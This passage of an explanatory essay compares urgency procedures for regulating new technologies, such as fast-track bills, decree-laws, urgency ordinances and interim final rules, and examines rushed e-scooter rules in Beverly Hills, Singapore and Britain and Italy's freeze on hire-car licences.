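# Urgency procedures for regulating new technologies, and what they cost in legitimacy

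## What is an urgency procedure, and which ordinary steps does it skip?

An urgency procedure is a lawful way of making a binding rule that shortens or skips ordinary steps because the rule-makers believe time is short. The resulting rule, ban or order is an urgency measure. Most countries have several such procedures, at different levels of government. A parliament can take a bill through all its stages in one day, an Italian or Spanish cabinet can issue a decree with the force of a statute, and a city council can pass an ordinance that takes effect the same evening. In the United States, a federal agency can publish a rule first and read the public's comments afterwards. In Europe, a regulator can order a single company to stop a practice before finishing its investigation.

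New technologies prompt these measures because a product can be on the streets, or on millions of phones, before legislators have agreed what to do about it. Cities and national governments have used them on shared electric scooters, ride-hailing apps, drones, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. Whether they were right to do so depends partly on what the extra time in the ordinary procedure achieves.

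### The ordinary procedure

The United Kingdom is a useful example because its officials write down how long each stage of making a statute should last. Work on a bill starts long before it reaches Parliament. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the manual that civil servants follow, ministers normally publish a green paper for discussion and a white paper with firmer proposals, and hold one or more rounds of public consultation. Consultation lets the people who will live under a rule tell its drafters what they have missed while the policy is still easy to change. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025), which compiles the tests the committee applies to bills, gives six weeks as the shortest feasible consultation outside exceptional circumstances.

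The bill then goes through five stages in each House, according to the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament*. At first reading, the government publishes the full text, usually with explanatory notes, and there is no debate. At second reading, members debate the principle. Most of the detailed work happens at committee stage, when a small group of MPs goes through the bill clause by clause and can question ministers, experts and affected organisations. At report stage, any MP may propose amendments, and at third reading the House votes on the result. The other House repeats these stages, the two Houses settle their differences, and the monarch assents.

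Members and outside groups use the pauses between a bill's stages to read the text, take advice and draft amendments. No fixed timetable governs these pauses, but official guidance recommends minimum lengths. For the Commons, the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* lists two weeks between publication and second reading, a week to ten days before committee, and another week before report. The Lords wait longer. The House of Lords Library's *Fast tracking legislation* gives two weekends before second reading, 14 days before committee, another 14 days before report if the bill is long and complex, and three clear sitting days before third reading. For a long bill, the minimum pauses add up to about ten weeks, and the Cabinet Office warns its bill teams not to expect a bill to move that fast.

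Even under the ordinary procedure, governments with a majority rarely lose. The Institute for Government notes that no government bill has fallen at second reading since 1986, and ministers table almost all the amendments that succeed in committee. The procedure mostly gives opponents time to persuade ministers to amend their own bill.

In the US, Congress can authorise agencies to issue rules that bind the public as statutes do (Congressional Research Service, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, 2025). Voters do not elect the officials who write these rules, so the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires those officials to hear from the public directly. A 1998 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, summarised the basic process in three steps: the agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, lets interested people send written data, views or arguments,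 and publishes the final rule 30 days before it takes effect. Lawyers call the first two steps notice and comment.

Under the U.S. Code (2014), the notice must give either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues, so that people know what they are commenting on. The current text, which OpenJurist reproduces, also requires a link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. The agency must then consider the comments and explain the basis and purpose of the rule it adopts, so that readers, and later a judge, have something to check the decision against. The final 30 days give those bound by the rule time to prepare.

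The steps for passing a city ordinance vary with state law and local charters, but California's general rules are a fair guide. A council introduces an ordinance at one meeting and must wait at least five days to pass it. It can do so only at a regular meeting, for which the city must post the agenda 72 hours ahead. Residents can speak before the council votes. The city then publishes the ordinance, which takes effect after 30 days. That delay gives residents time to learn the rule and to challenge it. If ten per cent of the city's registered voters sign a petition against the ordinance in that time, it does not take effect, and the council must repeal it or put it to a popular vote.

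### Legitimacy: input, process and output

These steps bear on a rule's legitimacy, which here means whether the people bound by it find it acceptable, not whether it is lawful. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for accepting a rule. Input legitimacy comes from people having had a say, directly or through those they elect. Output legitimacy comes from the rule solving the problem it addresses. Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist who writes on the European Union, later argued that this left out the process between the say and the result. She called that process "throughput" and judged it by how accountable, transparent and open to outside interests the rule-making is.

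A single step often serves more than one of the three kinds of legitimacy. Suppose a city proposes to ban scooters from pavements, and a wheelchair user writes in to say that the planned parking bays will block the dropped kerbs. She has had a say, the council's answer goes on the public record, and the final ordinance may work better. An urgency procedure that drops consultation can therefore reduce all three kinds, though it may also add to output legitimacy if the delay would have let people get hurt. Schmidt argues that strong results can make up for limited participation, but a good process cannot make up for a lack of either, and a bad process damages the legitimacy that comes from both. This matters because defenders of urgency procedures tend to justify them by their results.

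### Fast-track bills

Fast-track legislation is a bill that passes through all its parliamentary stages faster than normal. The term became common in Britain through the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009). The committee began by studying "emergency legislation" but dropped that phrase because a bill can be fast without concerning an emergency, and the reverse. Anthony Bradley, a constitutional lawyer, had pointed out that a bill may pass quickly through both Houses because it is too dull for any politician to want to discuss. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as war, terrorism or an event that threatens serious damage to welfare, the environment or security, and Parliament deals with many bills on such matters at its ordinary pace. The committee compared a fast-track bill to an express train that calls at all the usual stations but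 takes less time between them.

Northern Ireland's peace process and devolution settlement account for the largest group of fast-tracked bills. Other common reasons are routine, such as a drafting error, a public body's borrowing limit or a forthcoming event. The list attached to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's report includes a 1982 Scottish bill whose only purpose was to undo the unintended effects of an earlier repeal. The government sets some deadlines itself. In 2017 ministers hurried through the bill that let the prime minister give notice of leaving the EU, so that she could keep her promise to do so by the end of March. Public Law for Everyone's *European Union (Notification of Withdrawal) Bill* reports that the committee called this "a purely political deadline" but did not press the point, largely because the bill was short and simple.

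The 2009 inquiry by the House of Lords Constitution Committee listed over 30 fast-tracked bills in about 20 years. David Miers, a law professor at Cardiff, told the committee that this was "something less than five per cent of the total", and added that numbers were not the issue. The committee's working definition, taken from the Clerk of the House of Commons, covered bills that the government tells Parliament it must enact swiftly, and for which it uses its control of parliamentary time. The count is approximate, since the committee conceded that a different definition could add other bills and described degrees of haste with no clear cutoff. Six of the bills that went through the Commons in a day then had a normal passage in the Lords, including the Dangerous Dogs Bill of 1991, which Parliament passed after public alarm over dog attacks.

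The committee also named five constitutional principles for judging such bills. Parliament must maintain effective scrutiny in all situations. The law must remain technically good. Interested bodies and affected organisations must have the opportunity to influence it. The measure must be a proportionate, justified and appropriate response that does not jeopardise fundamental rights. Both government policy-making and the parliamentary process must stay transparent. A measure passes the legal test of proportionality if it suits its aim, goes no further than necessary, and does not do more harm than good. Of the three kinds of legitimacy, the principle about outside bodies concerns input, scrutiny and transparency concern process, and good law concerns output. Proportionality concerns both process and output, since it requires a reason for the measure and a result that justifies the harm.

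A government with a majority can easily fast-track a bill. Ministers ask the Commons to pass a motion limiting the time for debate, which needs only a simple majority. The Lords must agree to suspend Standing Order 44, a rule dating from 1715 that forbids taking two stages of a bill on one day. Ministers can also introduce the same bill in both Houses at once so that peers hold their second reading early, which can save up to a month, according to the Institute for Government. Ministers nearly always initiate fast-tracking, but in April and September 2019 MPs who opposed leaving the EU without a deal fast-tracked two bills against the government's wishes.

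No statute sets out what a government must show before it fast-tracks a bill. However, the Cabinet Office will not clear a fast-track bill for introduction unless its explanatory notes answer eight questions that the Lords committee drew up, beginning with why the bill needs to be fast-tracked.

The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 shows how far Parliament can compress the legislative process. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April 2025 to give ministers power to keep a privately owned steelworks at Scunthorpe running. The official record of the House of Commons (2025) shows the first reading that morning and an order for the second reading on the same day. According to Ghazi's article for the Constitution Society, *Anything but Ironclad*, the bill was published less than two hours before debate began, and the debates lasted under three hours in the Commons and under four in the Lords.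 The bill went through every formal stage, but outsiders lost the time to read it and tell a member what was wrong with it.

An Act passed quickly still stays in force until Parliament repeals it, unless it contains a sunset clause, which ends a law on a stated date if nobody renews it. The Coronavirus Act 2020 had one, but the steel Act does not. Peers proposed amendments that would have ended the steel Act or its main power on a set date, and dropped them without a vote after the minister promised regular reports to Parliament.

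### Decree-laws

A decree-law goes further, because it binds at once, before parliament has debated it. It is a government decree with the force of a statute, which parliament must confirm within a fixed time. Article 77 of the Italian constitution allows the government to issue one in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. The government must put the decree before parliament the same day, and if the two chambers do not convert it into law within 60 days, it is treated as if it had never been in force. Article 86 of the Spanish constitution gives the lower house 30 days to confirm or repeal a decree-law, and bars decree-laws on some subjects, including electoral law and the basic rights and freedoms of citizens.

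Parliament still debates the rule, but only after it has taken effect, so members are deciding whether to withdraw a rule that people already obey and that some have spent money because of. The deadline does give parliament a power it lacks under the British fast-track procedure, because the measure lapses if members do nothing.

### Urgency ordinances and moratoria

Cities use a simpler procedure, the urgency ordinance, which takes effect at once, without the usual readings and waiting period. In California a council may pass one at the meeting where a member introduces it, including a special meeting called at 24 hours' notice. The ordinance must be for the immediate protection of public peace, health or safety and must state the facts that make it urgent, and four-fifths of the council must vote for it. Without the usual 30-day wait, opponents also lose the chance to suspend the ordinance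 by petition. No other body has to confirm it, and it does not expire automatically. The law in effect lets a council act faster if it has a larger majority. That may be reasonable in a divided city, but the larger majority is easy to reach where one party holds nearly every seat.

A moratorium is a temporary stop on an activity, or on new licences for it, while officials prepare permanent rules. A legislature can impose one through ordinary procedure, but cities often use urgency ordinances, and California has a special form of these for land use. By a four-fifths vote, and without the usual zoning procedure, a council may prohibit a use of land that could conflict with a plan it is preparing, if it finds a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The council can do this without warning residents, but the ban lasts only 45 days. The council can extend it twice, to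 about two years in all, and each extension requires notice, a public hearing and another four-fifths vote.

### Interim final rules

A US agency that cannot wait for comments may issue an interim final rule, which becomes binding before the agency invites comments. The usual legal basis is the good cause exception, which lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include that finding and a brief statement of reasons in the rule. With good cause, it may also skip the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. It needs no prior approval, but courts can later review whether it had good cause.

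The exception covers two situations. Notice may be "unnecessary" because a rule is trivial, or it may be impracticable or against the public interest because the matter is pressing. In Recommendation 83-2, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, asked agencies to take comments after publication when they had relied on impracticability or the public interest. It saw no need for comments when public procedure was unnecessary. ACUS acknowledged that an agency is less likely to rethink its basic choices once a rule is out, and that even if it does, it may be unable to reverse the effects of a rule already in place.

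Despite its name, an interim final rule need not be temporary. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no expiry date and no deadline for replying to comments, so the rule stands until the agency replaces or withdraws it, a court sets it aside, or Congress overturns it by resolution. Congress does not have to approve the rule.

### Provisional orders

A provisional order is a regulator's temporary order to one firm, issued before the investigation is finished. It is unusual among urgency procedures because it sets no general rule. But where one firm supplies most of a new product, an order to that firm can have the effect of a national ban.

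European data protection law has a well-defined urgency procedure. Normally, when a company handles personal data across several EU countries, the national authorities must consult one another before any of them takes a binding decision. Under Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an authority may skip this consultation in exceptional circumstances, when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Its order applies only on its own territory and lasts at most three months. If the authority thinks final measures are also urgent, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, for a quick opinion or a binding decision. Similarly, in competition law, the European Commission may order interim measures against a firm when there is a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition and, at first sight, a breach of the rules.

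Both are examples of a standing power, an emergency power that legislators created in advance through ordinary legislation that also set its triggers and limits. The public debate over the power took place years earlier, when nobody could know which company or product it would be used to stop.

### The five shortcuts compared

The procedures save time in different ways. A fast-track bill gets fewer hours of debate, but still before the rule becomes binding, while decree-laws and interim final rules postpone debate until afterwards. Urgency ordinances require a larger majority, and provisional orders apply to only one firm for a short period. The table covers the British, Italian, Spanish, Californian, US federal and EU versions described above; other jurisdictions set different limits.

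| Shortcut | Who may start it | What they must show | What they skip | How long the result lasts | Who must confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track bill (UK) | Usually the government | No legal test; reasons in the explanatory notes | The pauses between stages and, often, consultation and evidence | Indefinitely, unless it has a sunset clause | Both Houses, before it binds |
| Decree-law (Italy, Spain) | The government | Extraordinary and urgent need | All parliamentary debate before the decree binds | 60 days in Italy, 30 in Spain, unless parliament confirms it | Parliament; in Spain, the lower house |
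| Urgency ordinance (California) | A city council, by four-fifths | Immediate need to protect peace, health or safety | The second meeting, the 30-day wait and the voters' petition | Indefinitely | Nobody beyond the council |
| Land-use moratorium (California) | A city council, by four-fifths | A current and immediate threat to health, safety or welfare | The usual zoning procedure | 45 days; about two years with extensions | The same council, after a public hearing, for each extension |
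| Interim final rule (US) | A federal agency | Good cause, with brief reasons in the rule | Notice, prior comment and often the 30-day wait | Until the agency or a court ends it | Nobody |
| Provisional order (EU data protection) | A national authority | Exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect rights | Consultation with other authorities and the full investigation | Up to three months | Nobody for the order itself; the European board can rule on urgent final measures |

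## What happened when governments rushed rules for e-scooters?

A rental company can put hundreds of electric scooters on a city's pavements overnight. Riders rent them by the minute through a phone app and leave them wherever the trip ends. The firms need no docks, so a city council may first learn of the scooters when residents complain. Beverly Hills debated and passed a ban on the same day in 2018. Singapore barred scooters from footpaths in 2019 with less than a day's notice. Britain, where scooters were already illegal on roads, hurried instead to allow them in 2020.

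### Beverly Hills, 2018

Bird, a Californian start-up, and its main competitor, Lime, began renting scooters in Beverly Hills without asking the city. By July 2018 officials had noticed a sharp rise in riding and several traffic collisions. The Los Angeles Times reported that in one week that month police issued more than 100 warnings and citations to riders without helmets or driving licences.

On the afternoon of 24 July, the Beverly Hills council held a public study session on whether to regulate or ban the scooters. It then added a ban to that evening's agenda as an "urgency" item, according to a city spokesman in the Los Angeles Times article *Bird sues Beverly Hills over its ban of motorized scooters*. The council passed the ban that night by four votes to one. For six months, nobody could ride a scooter on public property, leave one there or offer one for rent anywhere in the city.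 Companies had to pay $172 for each scooter the city picked up, according to CBSLA's *Bye Bye, BIRDie*. During the ban, council members hoped to meet the companies and write permanent rules.

The ban passed four to one, exactly the four-fifths majority that California requires for an urgency ordinance, so one more opponent would have stopped it from taking effect that night. The dissenter, Vice Mayor John Mirisch, argued that scooters would keep coming through the city and that a ban would only make more work for the police. The police chief backed the ban because the scooters were already distracting her officers.

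The council majority in Beverly Hills justified its immediate six-month ban on e-scooters by citing public safety and the companies' failure to plan or consult before they arrived. Only the first reason can justify an urgency ordinance. The mayor, Julian Gold, stressed both. According to FOX 11's *Beverly Hills votes to immediately ban electric scooters for 6 months*, he called the companies' conduct "disgusting" and said that begging for forgiveness did not mean getting it. The urgency ordinance took effect about five weeks sooner than an ordinary one would have. That is a real gain if riders are hitting people, but it does nothing about the companies' failure to plan or consult. Santa Monica, where Bird was based, chose a slower route. In June its council approved a 16-month pilot, to begin in September, and planned to use the results to write longer-term rules.

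Bird first sued to overturn a city's scooter ban on 1 November 2018. Two of its claims concerned the speed of the decision. Bird argued that the council had broken the state's 72-hour rule on meeting agendas. Bird (2018) also said in a statement that the council had given no facts to support the urgency.

Third, Bird argued that state law required the council to review the environmental effects of removing an emission-free form of transport. The council had skipped the review, saying there would be no such effects. Bird cited a survey in Portland, Oregon, in which nearly one in five riders said they would otherwise have made their last trip by car. More than a third said they would have walked, so the environmental case was weaker than Bird made it sound, but a review would have let the council weigh both figures before it voted.

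Bird's remaining claims would also have applied to a ban adopted at normal speed. It argued that the state's vehicle code gives scooter riders the same rights on the road as drivers. It also alleged that the police had treated it unfairly in enforcing the ban by impounding more than 1,000 scooters, charging over $100,000 to return them, and having officers run the appeal hearings. The city declined to comment when Bird filed the suit.

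It is unclear how the suit ended or what rule replaced the ban. Temporary bans in nearby cities were extended or relaxed slowly. Hermosa Beach's council voted unanimously to extend its ban until the following April or until it had agreed guidelines with two neighbouring cities, according to *Hermosa Council extends ban on shared scooters, bikes* in Easy Reader News. West Hollywood, which voted for a ban a month before Beverly Hills, still banned dockless vehicles in February 2021, when its *Ordinance No. 21-1132* (2021) exempted scooters in a pilot programme.

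### Singapore, 2019

Singapore's government considered e-scooters carefully before it acted in a hurry. In February 2017 its Parliament debated and passed the Active Mobility Act, which let people ride motorised personal devices on footpaths for the first time. The number of e-scooters grew from several thousand to nearly 100,000 in about four years. The government then added compulsory registration, lower speed limits on footpaths and a safe-riding course, but officers still caught about 350 offenders a month and accidents kept rising. On 21 September 2019 an elderly cyclist died after a collision with a scooter rider.

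On 4 November 2019, in answer to members' questions, Singapore's Senior Minister of State for Transport told Parliament that e-scooter riders could no longer use footpaths "from tomorrow". Lam's *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Transport* (2019) gave no end date for the ban. The penalties were a fine of up to S$2,000 and up to three months in jail, but the authorities would not enforce the ban strictly until 1 January 2020. Riders lost access to more than 5,500 km of footpaths. The Land Transport Authority's *E-scooters to be prohibited on all footpaths following safety review* (2019) explained that they could still use about 440 km of cycling paths, plus the park connectors. The minister also told the authority to reject every application to run a scooter-sharing service.

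The ban affected food-delivery riders most. *E-scooter footpath ban* (2019), a report republished by Nanyang Technological University, put their number at about 7,000. Hundreds of riders went to see their members of Parliament, and one petition against the ban drew more than 25,000 signatures. Lam had told Parliament that fewer than 30 per cent of riders at Deliveroo and Foodpanda used e-scooters, but he did not mention GrabFood, where more than a third did. Four days after the announcement, the government and three delivery firms offered S$7 million in grants to help riders switch to other vehicles.

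One newspaper reader approved of the ban but complained of its "hasty execution". Wong (2019) replied for the authority in *Decision to restore footpath safety painful but necessary*, arguing that another death would be "one too many" and pointing out that the ministry had warned Parliament on 7 October that a total ban was possible. The authority had also talked to the delivery companies before the announcement, so it could offer grants within the week. The riders got less than a day's notice. Denis Koh, who chaired a large group of scooter enthusiasts, thought delivery riders should have had three to six months to adjust. Lim Biow Chuan, a governing-party member of Parliament, warned that if someone died in the meantime, people would ask why the government had waited.

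Lim's is the best argument for acting overnight, but some facts weaken it. The rider in the September collision was on an unregistered scooter that broke the existing rules, so another rule might not have stopped him. At least 80,000 of the 100,000 registered scooters did not meet a fire-safety standard, and riding those on any public path was already due to become illegal on 1 July 2020. The footpath ban therefore came only eight months before a change that would have affected most riders anyway. For the first eight weeks of the ban, officers acted only against reckless riders, whom the speed limits already covered.

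Even so, many riders seem to have obeyed at once. By early January, accidents involving e-scooters on public paths had fallen by about 30 per cent, according to another *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Transport* (Lam, 2020). Two-thirds of people in a government telephone poll thought that footpaths had become safer. Lam did not give the accident counts or the comparison period, and a scheme that paid owners S$100 to scrap uncertified scooters had been running since September, so the ban may not explain the whole fall.

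Help for riders came more slowly than the ban. By 31 December the authority had approved 3,550 grant applications, but only a fifth of those riders had changed vehicles. Strict enforcement began the next day, while the others were still waiting, some on bicycles that the delivery firms lent for free.

The ban is still in force. The Parliament of Singapore's *Active Mobility (Amendment) Bill* (2020) replaced "a personal mobility device" with "a non-motorised personal mobility device" in one section of the Act, which appears to put the ban into the statute. According to the Land Transport Authority's *E-Scooters*, people may ride only on cycling paths, and individuals can no longer register a scooter.

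### Britain, 2020

British law treats e-scooters as motor vehicles, but they cannot meet most of the requirements, so people could not legally ride them on public roads. The government planned rental trials in four regions in 2021 to help decide whether to change the law. When Covid-19 cut the number of passengers that buses and trains could carry, ministers brought the trials forward and let any local authority apply to host one.

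UK ministers introduced the rules for e-scooter trials through regulations made under existing Acts, and these took effect without a vote in Parliament. The Department for Transport presented the regulations to Parliament on 30 June 2020, and they came into force on 4 July. The department said in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Scooter Trials and Traffic Signs (Coronavirus) Regulations* (2020) that it acted quickly because the country needed extra transport capacity immediately. It postponed the full assessment of the rules' effects until after they were in force.

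The public consultation ran for about two weeks, from 18 May to 2 June, which peers later criticised as too short. It still drew 2,194 responses and led the department to raise the maximum weight of a scooter from 35 kg to 55 kg and the maximum motor power from 350 to 500 watts, partly so that scooters could climb hills. However, the department had asked only what counted as an e-scooter and what rules riders should follow, not how many places should have them.

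The House of Lords' *Lords Committee questions escalation of e-scooter trials* (2020) reports the main objection of the committee that checks regulations, which was that it could not tell whether the government wanted a pilot or a quick way to expand transport, or whether the two aims were compatible. They conflict in practice because a pilot needs a few well-chosen places and normal conditions, while a transport programme needs as many places as possible. The trials also began when hardly anyone was travelling normally.

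Peers debated the rules for less than an hour on 29 September, almost three months after they took effect. By then, according to Hansard (2020), the official record, six areas had trials and ministers had approved eleven more. In Coventry, the operator, Voi, had stopped its service after five days because people were riding on pavements. Lord Rosser, who opened the debate, warned that people would suspect ministers had already decided to legalise scooters. The minister, Baroness Vere, thanked the committee for pointing out her department's omissions and said she had been assured that they would not happen again. She defended the trials, arguing that the country needed temporary ones because evidence about scooters was limited.

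The extra transport did not come as quickly as the department had hoped. It had wanted every trial running by the end of August. In late September Vere expected most to be running by mid-October, and London's did not start until 2021. Some places did get a useful service early, and Lord Berkeley told the House that people in Northampton had taken 40,000 rides in three weeks. But the department later gave the slow start as its first reason for keeping the trials going. The Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025) lists five extensions:

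| New end date | The department's reason |
|---|---|
| March 2022 (originally November 2021) | More time for evidence after a slow start during the pandemic |
| November 2022 | New safety guidance, issued in February 2022 |
| 31 May 2024 | Time to consider what further evidence it needed |
| May 2026 | More evidence on use, safety and the environment, and on how travel had changed since the pandemic |
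| May 2028 | Gaps in the evidence on safety, local conditions and the new government's aims |

The shortage of transport that justified the rush is not among these reasons. The fourth suggests a drawback of starting early, since researchers gathered their first data while the pandemic was distorting how people travelled, and the department needed more data from ordinary times. It published a first evaluation in December 2022 and planned to finish a second in 2026. A committee of MPs had wanted a decision by April 2022, according to *Timely decision needed on e-scooter approval, say MPs*, published by CIHT, a body for transport professionals.

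The extensions were possible because the regulations have no end date. The department put time limits on the trials and on the orders that approve particular scooters, and kept the power to extend the orders until ministers decided what to do. It also left out the clause requiring a formal review, reasoning that the programme evaluating the trials would review the regulations separately. It expected a later law to amend or revoke the regulations, but none has followed. *London's e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending* (Musa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government was promising only to act "when Parliamentary time allows".

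The trials have gone fairly well. People made six million journeys on London's rental scooters between September 2023 and August 2026, and nobody has died in a collision involving one since the London trial began. About one trip in 100,000 led to a serious injury in the first phase, and the rate was lower in the next two years. But private scooters are still illegal on public roads, and the rental firms do not know whether they will have a business after May 2028. They have long asked for a permanent law, but they welcome each extension because they would have to leave the country if the trials simply ended. *England extends e-scooter trials but operators face continued uncertainty* (Thorpe, 2025) describes the result as a cycle of temporary extensions.

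### How the three measures compare

| | Beverly Hills | Singapore | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it did | Banned scooters | Banned scooters from footpaths | Allowed rental scooters in trial areas |
| Reason for haste | Public safety, plus anger at the firms | Rising accidents and a death | Lost transport capacity in the pandemic |
| Who had a say beforehand | People at that day's council meetings | Delivery firms, in private talks | 2,194 respondents in about two weeks |
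| Time from announcement to effect | Hours | Less than a day, with penalties mostly delayed by eight weeks | Four days |
| Stated term | Six months | None | Until November 2021 |
| Actual term | Unclear | Still in force in 2026 | Until at least May 2028 |

Britain's consultation was short, but it was the only one of the three that came early enough to change the rule. In Singapore, riders who protested after the rule was made got money, and in Beverly Hills the company went to court. Singapore's private talks with delivery firms were a poor substitute for public consultation, because the firms could arrange a grant scheme but had less to lose than the riders, whose earnings depended on the scooters.

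Singapore's ban has lasted almost seven years and Britain's trials will have run for nearly eight, but the length matters more in Britain. Singapore's government never called its ban temporary, and lifting it would bring back the danger the government cited, fast scooters on narrow paths. Britain's ministers defended a hurried decision partly by promising that the trials would be short. The trials were planned to last 16 months and will have run about six times as long, without the vote in Parliament on permanent rules that they were supposed to prepare for.

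## What happened when governments rushed rules for ride-hailing?

When ride-hailing apps such as Uber arrived, governments already licensed taxis, often in fixed numbers, so they had to decide which licence the new drivers needed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Uber provides a transport service, which left each member state free to ban drivers without a professional licence. In Italy, services such as Uber Black therefore depend on the licence for hire cars with a driver, which is much older than the apps. If a government stops issuing those licences, this kind of ride-hailing can't grow, even if no rule mentions apps.

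Italy froze new licences by decree-law in December 2018, promising to issue them again once it had a national register of firms. The freeze lasted about five and a half years, until the Constitutional Court struck it down. In August 2018, New York City stopped issuing most new licences for what was meant to be one year, and it was still refusing them in February 2026.

### Italy's freeze on new licences

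Since 1992 Italian law has treated taxis and hire cars as separate trades. Taxis wait at ranks, take anyone who asks, work set shifts and charge fares fixed by the city. Hire cars wait in a garage until a customer books, and the driver and customer agree a price. Municipalities license both. *Nuove disposizioni in materia di autoservizi pubblici non di linea*, a briefing by the staff of the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house, put the hire-car trade at over 80,000 firms and about 200,000 workers.

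Between 2008 and 2018, seven decree-laws imposed, suspended or revised the rules for hire cars. The strictest, from the end of 2008, made drivers start every ride at their garage and return there afterwards. The state suspended it almost at once because it feared the effect on competition. In 2010 another decree-law promised a ministerial decree with better rules within 60 days. Governments and parliaments moved that deadline 12 times, and the ministry never issued the decree. Parliament told the government to reform the whole sector by August 2018, but the government missed the deadline.

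The latest suspension of the 2008 rules was due to end on 31 December 2018. On 29 December the government issued decree-law 143, which replaced them with milder ones. It justified the urgency by pointing out that the old rules would otherwise apply from New Year's Day, a deadline the state had set a year earlier.

But the same decree-law banned municipalities from issuing new hire-car licences, and the deadline did not justify treating this as urgent. The ban did not apply to taxi licences. It was to last until a national electronic register of taxi and hire-car firms was fully operating. The transport ministry had a year and €1 million to set up the register, but the ban would continue if the register was late. The government did not attach an assessment of the decree's effects.

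Parliament heard objections to the freeze only after it was in force. On 16 January 2019 the competition authority, AGCM, asked a committee of the lower house to delete the freeze. AGCM's *Audizione dell'Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2019) warned that it would worsen a chronic shortage of cars in the big cities. Rome had last issued hire-car licences in 1993, so smaller towns nearby had been licensing cars to meet the demand. Federnoleggio Confesercenti's *Criticità del D.L. 29/12/2018 n. 143 e osservazioni per modifiche* (2019), a submission from a hire-car trade body, argued that the decree was unconstitutional and against EU law.

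By then the main debate had moved to the Senate. The day before AGCM's testimony, Economy Sicilia's *Confesercenti Sicilia* (2019) reported that the decree's text had been added to a Senate bill on simplifying business rules. Hire-car operators complained that they had been promised further talks before the decree became law. Parliament passed the bill, including the freeze, in February 2019. Italian lawyers usually cite the freeze as part of decree-law 135 of 2018 because the bill converted that decree into law.

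### Why the register stayed unfinished

On 19 February 2020 the ministry issued a decree that would have made the register fully operational on 2 March. The next day it suspended that decree until it had issued another one, on the electronic sheet in which hire-car drivers record their trips. The legal deadline for the trip-sheet decree had been 30 June 2019, but four years later the ministry still had not issued it.

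The design of the freeze gave the ministry a reason to wait. A minister who switched the register on would have let new competitors into the market and had to answer to taxi drivers and existing hire-car firms. Leaving it off took no effort and kept the ban in place. The delay harmed would-be drivers and their passengers, who could not force a vote and had no fixed date when the ban would end. The ministry had a one-year target but faced no consequence for missing it.

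A decree-law lapses unless parliament confirms it in time, but once Parliament had confirmed the freeze, it stayed in force as long as the ministry did nothing. The Constitutional Court did not find that the ministry had stalled on purpose. Even without bad faith, an overworked ministry would have put off a task when the delay caused it no trouble.

While its unfinished register still kept out new hire cars, the government issued a decree-law in August 2023 to address the shortage of taxis. It allowed large cities and those with airports to increase their taxi licences by up to 20 per cent. Camera dei deputati's *Trasporto di persone mediante autoservizi pubblici non di linea* (2026) lists this increase among the measures in force.

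### How the Constitutional Court came to the case

The national government's attempt to enforce the freeze led to the case that ended it. In April 2023 the southern region of Calabria passed a law giving up to 200 hire-car licences to a transport company, Ferrovie della Calabria. The region said it needed the cars for a growing number of tourists. The national government sued, arguing that Calabria had to hold an open competition and that the freeze barred new licences.

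In 2020, in an earlier case brought by Calabria, the Constitutional Court struck down the duty to return to the garage after each ride as disproportionate. It upheld the freeze, but on the understanding that the freeze would last only as long as strictly needed to set up the register. Three years later the government was relying on a freeze that had already lasted far longer than that.

The Court could not apply the freeze to Calabria without deciding whether the freeze was lawful, and nobody had formally asked it that question. Normally another court refers a doubtful law to it, or a region or the national government challenges one directly. Corte costituzionale's *Ordinanza 35/2024* (2024), published on 7 March 2024, suspended the Calabria case and raised the question on the Court's own initiative, as ANITRAV, an association of passenger transport firms, had urged. The Court reasoned that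 it, of all courts, could not be obliged to apply unconstitutional laws.

In the same order, the Court said that the law itself was at fault. This mattered because the Court judges laws, and a good law does not become unconstitutional when officials apply it badly, so the government could have argued that only the ministry was to blame. The law ended the ban only when the register worked, and let the ministry decide when that would be. Together, these two provisions allowed the ministry to block new licences indefinitely, and it had already done so for five years.

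### Judgment 137 of 2024

The government defended the freeze as a temporary pause, saying it needed a clear picture of the market before it could plan how many licences to allow. In February 2024, the ministry had begun talks with the industry about a new register decree. The Corte costituzionale rejected this defence in *Sentenza 137/2024*, published on 19 July 2024, and struck down the freeze on three grounds.

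The Court dealt first with reasonableness and proportionality, which it derives from Article 3 of the constitution. In 2020 it had judged the freeze as written, and a short stop while officials counted firms seemed reasonable. In 2024 it looked at how the rule had worked over time and found that it contradicted its own purpose. The freeze was meant to last while officials quickly mapped the market, but the law let them keep it in place indefinitely, and a ban of unlimited length had no rational connection with a short administrative task.

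The harm was also out of proportion to any benefit. Demand for rides already far exceeded supply, and the freeze protected existing firms from newcomers. The Court said this harmed older and frail people in big cities who cannot manage buses or trains and need to reach medical care, as well as business travellers and tourists. Because people need transport to exercise many other rights, the Court treated the shortage as more than a loss to consumers.

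The second ground was Article 41, which protects private enterprise. The state may limit that freedom for reasons of social utility, but the Court found no such reason for the freeze. It described the freeze as a response to protectionist demands, in a market that AGCM had repeatedly criticised for being closed to newcomers.

The third ground was the EU right to set up a business in another member state. The Court relied on *Prestige and Limousine*, a Spanish case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in June 2023. Spain's government had also issued a decree-law on hire cars in 2018, but the case concerned a cap of one hire-car licence for every thirty taxi licences. The EU court ruled that a country may restrict entry to the trade only for an overriding public reason, such as managing traffic or protecting the environment, and that the restriction must be proportionate. The Italian court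 found no such reason for an open-ended freeze.

### Why the late decree did not save the freeze

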